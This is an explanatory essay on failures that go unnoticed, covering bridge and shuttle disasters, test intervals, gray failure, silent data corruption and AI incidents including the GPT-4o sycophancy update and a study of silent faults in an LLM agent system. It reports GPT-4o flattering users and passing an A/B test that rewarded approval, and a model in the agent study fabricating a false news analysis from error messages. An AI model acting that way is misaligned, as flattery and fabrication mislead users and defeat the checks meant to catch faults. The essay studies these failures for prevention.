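OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, then gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

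The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

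| Check before the launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, run on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unfavourable impressions because users had responded well in an A/B test. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The test was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained with those ratings as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore pass. The experts judged the model by their own idea of how it should behave, which the ratings had not shaped.

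After two days of monitoring the launch, including feedback from users, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to experts' spot checks and let some users try new versions early.

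The first account also included promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. These measures are less convincing, since a person who enjoys flattery may stay satisfied for a long time and choose the most flattering personality. A sycophancy test can catch what such a person would miss, because its result doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased.

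Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, called the problem an "AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's second account to the report a company publishes after an outage. Whether the model malfunctioned depends on what you take to be its design. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so by that standard the flattering answers were a malfunction. Judged by the reward signals, training worked as designed, and the design error was in how OpenAI chose and weighted the signals. Both descriptions are accurate, but an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the second, because no part had broken and the same signals would probably have produced the same behaviour again.

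### Automation bias

People also accept wrong answers from systems that weren't trained to please them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors scored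 the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted it.

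Doctors who received a planted error also didn't get the correct advice that the others received, and some of them might have reached the wrong diagnosis unaided. Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, it can't separate these doctors from those whom the error misled.

Experience seems to give only partial protection. "Augmentation or erosion" describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

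Researchers can measure the effect more directly by recording people's own answers before showing them the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimates, then made 560 assessments with AI support. They gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. The study reports an automation bias rate of 7 per cent (38 out of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the expert was already wrong or the AI was right, so wrong advice must have overturned right answers at a higher rate than this.

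### Users who reject good advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources. If doctors simply believed whatever a good model told them, they would do about as well as the model alone. The doctors in the study may have dismissed good answers, or they may have asked less useful questions than the researchers did. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial found that AI helped doctors, but doctors using AI were still not automatically better than the AI alone.

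*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look equally similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot when it was right.

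*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in the same people. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The table shows the cases in which either the doctor or the system, but not both, was right at first.

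| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Adopted CORA's answer in 110 (64.3%) and did not in 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%) and gave it up in 17 |

The doctors rejected good advice at about the same rate as they accepted bad advice. But CORA was usually right when it disagreed with them, so rejecting good advice left 61 wrong answers, while accepting bad advice produced only 17. Teaching these doctors only to be more sceptical might have made their results worse. Those 17 errors were 35 per cent of the cases in which automation bias was possible but only 2 per cent of all 736 decisions, so the error rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

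The doctors checked whether CORA's sources supported its answers. This was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. When CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

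## What a long record of success shows

If only a fifth of a chatbot's failures leave a trace in its users' messages, a long stretch without complaints is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Engineers had this problem long before chatbots. The civil engineer Henry Petroski argued in several books that success can hide a weakness in a design and tempt later designers to reduce its margins, the amount by which it is stronger than it needs to be.

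### From the Brooklyn Bridge to Tacoma Narrows

In *Success Through Failure*, Petroski imagines that the Titanic missed the iceberg. The ship keeps crossing the Atlantic, and each crossing strengthens its reputation as unsinkable. Rival companies copy it, building larger ships with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats. These ships all share its weakness, but nobody finds out until one hits an iceberg. According to an interview in Scientific American, people reasoned in much the same way before the real sinking. Ships crossed at their usual speed and almost never hit icebergs, which people took as proof that crews knew how to avoid them.

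Petroski's real example is the suspension bridge. Wind had destroyed many early ones, and British engineers concluded that suspension bridges could not carry railways. John Roebling instead studied the collapses and identified three defences against wind: a heavy deck, trusses (stiff frameworks along the deck) and stays (extra cables to steady it). His Niagara bridge of 1854 carried trains and withstood the wind. Later engineers treated his Brooklyn Bridge as a success to copy and gradually dropped the defences.

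| Bridge | Opened | Defences against wind |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 1883 | Weight, trusses and stays |
| Williamsburg | 1903 | Weight and a very deep truss |
| George Washington | 1931 | Weight alone |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | Almost none: a light, narrow and shallow deck |

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell in the wind from the start, and people drove over it for fun. After four months it began to twist, and within hours it collapsed. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine had already started to undulate in 1939. Engineers disagreed about the cause of the movement and how to fix it, but apparently none of them feared an imminent collapse.

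In a 2012 lecture reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, Petroski made the stronger claim that "prolonged success leads to failure". His cases can't establish that, because he picked a line of bridges that ended in a famous collapse. Alex Groce, a computer scientist who recommends Petroski's books to programmers, notes that they make a general claim about design but consist largely of extended anecdotes. Testing the claim would require listing many designs with long records of success, including ones nobody writes about, and comparing how often they failed when engineers reduced the margins and when they didn't. Reducing a margin can also be right. The George Washington Bridge opened without a stiffening truss and was, in Petroski's words, an "enormous success", because it was too massive for the wind to move much.

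The bridges do show that the process can happen and how it happens. Petroski also made a prediction, which is a fairer test than an example chosen afterwards. He warned that designers were building longer and sleeker cable-stayed bridges, whose cables run straight from the towers to the deck, before anyone fully understood how wind moved the cables.

### The space shuttle's O-rings

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the gas in, but on earlier flights gas had eroded some of them or blown past them. According to Physics Today, two NASA engineers had urged a redesign of the joint in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew.

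The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials used the successful flights to argue that the shuttle was safe. On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

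Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would stay below a third. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice the predicted value.

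A change in the definition of failure can produce a clean record, as it did for the space shuttle's main engines. According to Feynman, the Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure and certified an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. NASA certified one set of blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had found cracks at exactly that age. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked ones between flights, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

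NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### How departures from the design became normal

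Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch Challenger, disagreed. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote, as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the engineers had analysed the damage and believed it was safe to fly.

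Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls the process the normalization of deviance. Each time the engineers found a departure from the expected performance, they judged it acceptable, and that judgement became the starting point for the next one. She describes three reasons why the warnings didn't alarm them:

- Some were mixed. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem.
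- Some were weak. The damage exceeded the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur.
- Some became routine. Damage occurred so often that it seemed to be how the machine worked.

Mixed results mislead even careful people. If damage occurs at random on one flight in four, three out of four flights after a useless repair will be undamaged.

The senior officials who reviewed each launch relied on the project engineers' analysis, so their review confirmed the engineers' judgement without testing it. Vaughan points out that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and knew that the rings were not performing as designed, but no longer regarded this as a danger.

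Her account of what people believed about the risk is compatible with Feynman's account of the risk itself, but hers better explains why NASA repeated the mistake after replacing the managers responsible. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Days after the accident, the head of the shuttle programme held up a similar piece and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

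### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss is an event in which chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people treat such events as warnings. Students, along with NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

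In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports a later study, with Matthew Cronin, in which members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had narrowly escaped flood damage bought less than those who hadn't.

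An invented example shows how much a near miss should change someone's mind. Suppose engineers think a new rocket is equally likely to have a risky design or a safe one, with these chances on each flight:

| | Disaster | Near miss | Trouble-free flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky design | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Safe design | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Before the first flight, they should put the chance of disaster at 5.5 per cent, the average of 10 and 1. If the flight is a near miss, the design is now ten times as likely to be the risky one, and the estimate for the next flight rises:

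Chance that the design is risky = 20 ÷ (20 + 2) = 91 per cent

Chance of disaster = 0.91 × 10% + 0.09 × 1% = 9.2 per cent

But if they record the flight only as "no disaster", the chance that the design is risky becomes 90 ÷ (90 + 99) = 48 per cent, and the estimate falls to 5.3 per cent. So the same flight can be evidence of danger or of safety, depending on how they record it. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* also warns that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one with a single freak failure.

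A narrow escape doesn't always reassure people. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane after a harmless near miss, but not after one with obvious damage. Most of this research uses imaginary scenarios, but *Close encounters* (Dillon) describes a study of real evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. The unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

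### The rule of three

Even a record with no near misses supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

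(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be less than 5 per cent. Supporting the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 in this way would have required about 300,000 successful launches, and NASA had 24 before Challenger's last flight.

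The rule takes for granted that someone notices every failure. If people notice only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of a noticed failure on each trial is *pd*. Putting *pd* in place of *p* gives:

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

| Trials with no noticed failure | Share of failures noticed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | *d* = 1 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | *d* = 0.1 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

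In the second case, the system might have failed about 30 times. On average, people would have noticed three of those failures, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they would have noticed none.

The record isn't enough to estimate *d*, because it contains only the failures that somebody noticed. Someone has to compare at least some of the outputs with a standard that would expose every failure. This can be more efficient than collecting a longer record. If experts thoroughly check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. People who notice only a tenth of the failures would have to watch 3,000 outputs without noticing any to get the same bound.

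### How far a car must drive

Makers of self-driving cars often cite the distance their cars have driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to go to demonstrate its safety in this way. Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet needs:

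3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) = about 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would require data from about 96 deaths. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

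Companies now have far larger fleets. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with benchmarks for human drivers. They found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries. That distance was enough to compare injuries but not deaths, which are much rarer. Cars exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 54 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since, so later totals can support firmer conclusions.

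People notice almost every road death, so *d* is close to 1. It can be much lower for other failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus that has no camera.

### When past trials stop counting

The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and the failure rate to stay the same. Asking a program the same question 3,000 times counts as only one trial if the program always gives the same answer to the same question.

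A software update can change the failure rate. Suppose a car completes 3,000 trips without a failure, then receives new driving software and completes another 100. If the update changed nothing relevant, all 3,100 trips count and the bound on the failure rate is 3/3,100, or about 0.1 per cent. If the new software behaves differently throughout, only the last 100 trips count and the bound is 3 per cent. Usually part of the old record still applies, and an engineer has to argue how much, based on what changed. Developers who update a system every few weeks may never build up a long record for any one version.

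A new environment has the same effect. If 2,970 of the first 3,000 trips were in dry weather and 30 were in snow, the bound for driving in snow is 3/30, or 10 per cent. A company that moved the car to a snowy city and still quoted 0.1 per cent would be assuming the old mix of weather. Similarly, Uber's many earlier trips along the route of the Tempe crash were little evidence of how its cars would respond to someone pushing a bicycle across the road.

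### What a clean record is evidence of

None of this makes a long record worthless. A safe system is more likely than a dangerous one to produce a clean record, so the record should raise confidence in the system, by an amount that depends on which failure rates it can rule out. For the shuttle's 24 launches, the calculation is:

| True chance of losing a shuttle per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
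|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The launches were strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 5, but they were little help in choosing between the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000. Feynman also looked at earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

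A record can also be good evidence about one kind of failure and no evidence about another, because *d* differs between them. A shopkeeper notices every time her till jams, so 3,000 sales without a jam show that it jams less than about once in 1,000 sales. If neither she nor her customers ever check the tax rate, *d* is zero for a wrong rate, and the 3,000 sales are no evidence that the tax on any receipt was right.

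## Testing for failures that raise no alarm

Some failures, like the wrong tax rate on the shopkeeper's till, never show up in normal use. An aircraft's emergency equipment can also fail without anyone noticing, so maintenance engineers schedule some tests purely to find things that have already failed.

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which Nowlan and Heap wrote at United Airlines for the US Department of Defense, explains the method. They say that an observer can detect a failure only if she is in a position to see it, which can mean being in the right place, at the right moment or with the right equipment, and has a standard for recognizing it as a failure. A pilot who sees erratic engine readings may shut down a healthy engine, because she can't tell from the cockpit that the instrument is at fault. Even if she knows that loose turbine blades are dangerous, she has no reason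 to suspect them, because the engine runs normally with them. A mechanic finds them by turning the turbine slowly and feeling the blades with a probe.

### Hidden functions

Nowlan and Heap call a function evident if the crew will notice its loss during their normal duties, and hidden if they won't. An engine's fire detector has a hidden function. It is active whenever the engine runs, but it gives no signal when there is no fire or when it is broken. The fire extinguisher's function is also hidden, because the extinguisher does nothing until the crew need it.

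Losing a hidden function does no harm by itself, but it removes the protection against a second failure. Some aircraft control the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) through two shafts, one inside the other. If one shaft breaks, the other still works and the pilot feels no difference. If the second then breaks, she loses control of the elevators.

Suppose each of two devices has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight. If both work at takeoff and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed before takeoff, the chance of losing the other as well is 1 in 100. The risk of having no working device is then 100 times as high, but the flight looks the same to everyone on board.

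The remedy is a failure-finding task, a scheduled inspection for failures that have already happened. Nowlan and Heap reserve it for items that engineers can't protect in another way, such as by spotting wear before the item fails. Designers can also make a hidden function evident by adding a warning light, though a failure of the light itself may go unnoticed. Some functions, such as fire warning, are so important that crews or mechanics test them before every flight.

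### How often to test

Suppose a hospital has a backup generator that fails at a constant rate *r*. Engineers test it at intervals of *T* and immediately repair whatever they find. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the generator has failed is:

1 − e^(−*rt*) ≈ *rt*, when *rt* is small

The chance rises steadily from 0 just after one test to *rT* just before the next. Its average over the interval is the generator's unavailability, *U*, which is the share of the time that it would not work if the hospital needed it:

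*U* ≈ (0 + *rT*)/2 = *rT*/2

*T* ≈ 2*U*/*r*

If the generator fails once in ten years on average, *r* is 0.1 per year. If the hospital can tolerate an unavailability of 1 per cent:

*T* ≈ 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks

Testing once a year would raise the unavailability to about 5 per cent. If the mains supply fails every two years on average, the hospital would lose all power about once in 40 years with yearly tests, and once in 200 years with tests every ten weeks.

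The average can hide periods of higher risk. The generator is tested every ten weeks, and just before each test the chance that it has failed is 2 per cent, twice the average. In *FRANTIC*, a guide to a program for analysing nuclear safety systems, Vesely and Goldberg (1977) point out that two systems with the same average can have very different peaks, and that an accident is most likely at a peak.

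Nowlan and Heap describe a similar case, in which a hidden function fails once in 2,000 hours on average and mechanics inspect it every 500 hours. The function has a 78 per cent chance of surviving from one inspection to the next, so its average availability is about 89 per cent. They say that engineers often aim for 95 per cent when a double failure would not endanger anyone. That would require an inspection every 200 hours, according to the formula.

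### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, which is wrong for a battery that wears out with age. It assumes that the generator is no more likely to fail during a power cut than at other times, which is wrong if a flood can disable both the mains and the generator. It also assumes that the test takes no time, does no harm and detects every failure.

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, dropped the assumption that tests take no time. If the generator can't respond to a power cut during a test, and each test lasts *τ*, then:

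*U* ≈ *rT*/2 + *τ*/*T*

Frequent tests reduce the first term but increase the second. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*τ*/*r*). For the hospital's generator and a two-hour test, the figures are:

| Interval between tests | Unavailable through undetected failure | Unavailable through testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| About 25 days (the optimum) | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.68% |
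| 10 weeks | 0.96% | 0.12% | 1.08% |
| 1 year | 5.0% | 0.02% | 5.0% |

Any interval between about 16 and 38 days would keep the total within 10% of its minimum, so engineers can choose a good one without knowing the failure rate precisely.

A test can also cause the failure it is looking for. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several ways this happens. For example, a test can introduce a defect that causes a failure later, or a technician can disconnect the wrong component. Suppose that after 1 test in 200 a technician leaves the generator switched to manual, so it won't start by itself. If nobody notices until the next test, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the unavailability, whatever the interval. Even ignoring the time the tests take, the hospital would have to test every five weeks instead of ten to stay at 1 per cent. If it happened after 1 test in 100, no interval would be short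 enough. Nowlan and Heap's statement that failure-finding tasks are always effective if the interval is short enough is therefore true only of tests that don't cause failures.

The assumption that the test detects every failure matters most for the failures in this section. Suppose the engineers start the generator at each test but never connect it to the building, and one failure in ten is in the switch that connects them. Vesely and Goldberg treat such failures as unrepaired until someone does a better test. The switch fails at a rate of 0.01 per year, so after five years there is about a 5 per cent chance that it is broken. That is five times what the hospital can tolerate, and even daily tests of the engine would not detect the broken switch.

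### Gray failure

Large computer services check their machines every few seconds, which is usually often enough, but the checks may miss failures that affect users. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Gray Failure*. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) summarises their definition as parts of a system degrading while its failure detectors report that they are healthy. The difference between what the detector measures and how the system performs for the application is called differential observability.

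For example, a monitor might send each server a short message every five seconds and count the server as healthy if it replies. A server with a failing disk can still reply from memory, and so pass every check, even if a third of its customers' requests time out. In Nowlan and Heap's terms, the monitor is in the wrong position to detect the failure. A better monitor would send the kind of request a customer sends, by the same route, and check that the right data come back.

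### Processors that miscalculate

In silent data corruption, a computer returns or stores a wrong result without any error signal, and the program carries on as if the result were right. In *Cores that Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google traced some cases to individual processor cores, the units of a chip that carry out calculations. They found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Such a core may make mistakes only in certain operations, so it can pass a general test and still corrupt one program's data.

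One of Google's defective processor cores made a mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting. Encrypting and decrypting a file on that core therefore returned the original file, but decrypting it on another core produced gibberish. Repeating a calculation is a better test if the repeat runs on a different core, because two cores are unlikely to have the same defect.

Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even a rare defect will occur. In its report on the *Gemini* models (2023), Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors. It attributes six of them, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. At that rate, a single processor would have one such interruption in about 400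 years, so a developer who tested a few processors for a month would almost certainly find nothing.

These figures are also probably too low, because Meta could count only the corruption that somebody detected. A slightly wrong number may not stop the training, and the developers would then have a slightly different model from the one they should have got, with no correct version to compare it with.

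### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. The table is based on Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Start | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Deployed on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
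| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in programs | 2 September |
| New code triggered a bug in a compiler | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

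The compiler bug had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks one of the likelier tokens. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its code occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden a second bug, in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine was supposed to be inexact only about improbable tokens, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

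Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Anthropic says these steps missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still earn full marks. The evaluation scores also varied by chance.

Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally answers 80 per cent correctly, and a request sent to the wrong server is half as likely to succeed. If 0.8 per cent of requests go there, the expected score falls by 0.3 points, but chance alone can easily move it by 2.5 points in either direction. If 16 per cent go there, the expected score falls by 6.4 points, well outside that range. But engineers would see even that drop only if the benchmark's questions were routed in the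 same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it has developed more sensitive evaluations and will run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch faults like this one.

Users could see the failures, but their reports were hard to interpret. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Later, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes and taken measures against each by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

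### Silent incidents in one agent system

Wu studied a longer series of failures in a much smaller system, a personal assistant that uses language models to run about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes, and sends the results to its owner's phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures during which every automatic indicator showed no problem. The system had 4,286 automated tests by the end of the study. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

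| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or its software | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A standard text tool stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| Mistaken design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
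| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The backups failed because the operating system denied the backup program access to the disk. It also denied the tools meant to find the cause access, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Such tools need to report when they are denied access, rather than returning the same result as when they find nothing.

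The fabricated news began with one malformed character, which cut short a request to a language model. The program saved the resulting error messages where it should have saved summaries of notes. Another model call then searched the saved text for themes and produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis had happened, but the owner received the analysis as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour and considers it specific to systems built on language models. One of the four cases doesn't fit that claim well, because an ordinary script produced the false report. The script sent out leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it. Language models do make such reports more convincing, since they can write a fluent account of almost anything they receive.

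About 70 per cent of the failures were found because a person read the system's messages and noticed something odd. Automated tests found almost none, largely because Wu included only silent failures, and a failure caught by a test did not count as silent. A review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The system's audit, a daily run of checks on its own rules, would not have fully caught any of them in advance, and in 12 cases it had no check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

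Checks can also fail silently. The program that ran the audit looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in another. For months it ran nothing for those 67 and recorded a pass each time. The operators found the mistake when they deliberately broke something to try out a new check, and the check still passed. Wu now requires this kind of test for every new check. It is a failure-finding task in Nowlan and Heap's sense, because a working check and a broken one look the same until something goes wrong.

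The study covers one system on one computer with one unusually attentive owner, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The sample leaves out failures that nobody had found by the end of the study, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may have been more than 60 days.

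### Tests that share the mistake

All these methods find hidden malfunctions, such as a generator that won't start, a processor core that miscalculates or a router that picks the wrong server. But a system with a design error will pass the same tests if whoever wrote them took the expected results from the mistaken specification.

This happened with the program in Wu's study that looked for a file in three wrong places. Its tests put the file where the programmer expected it, so the program always found it, but on the live system the file was somewhere else. Running the tests more often or sabotaging them would not have revealed the error, because the tests worked and would have failed if the program had stopped looking in those places.

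The hospital's generator could have the same problem. Suppose its specification lists the power needs of the wards but omits a new operating theatre. Every ten weeks the engineers test the generator at the specified load and it passes, but in the first real power cut it overloads and shuts down. Nowlan and Heap write that no form of maintenance can make equipment more reliable than its design allows. Testing equipment only against its specification can't reveal this limit either.

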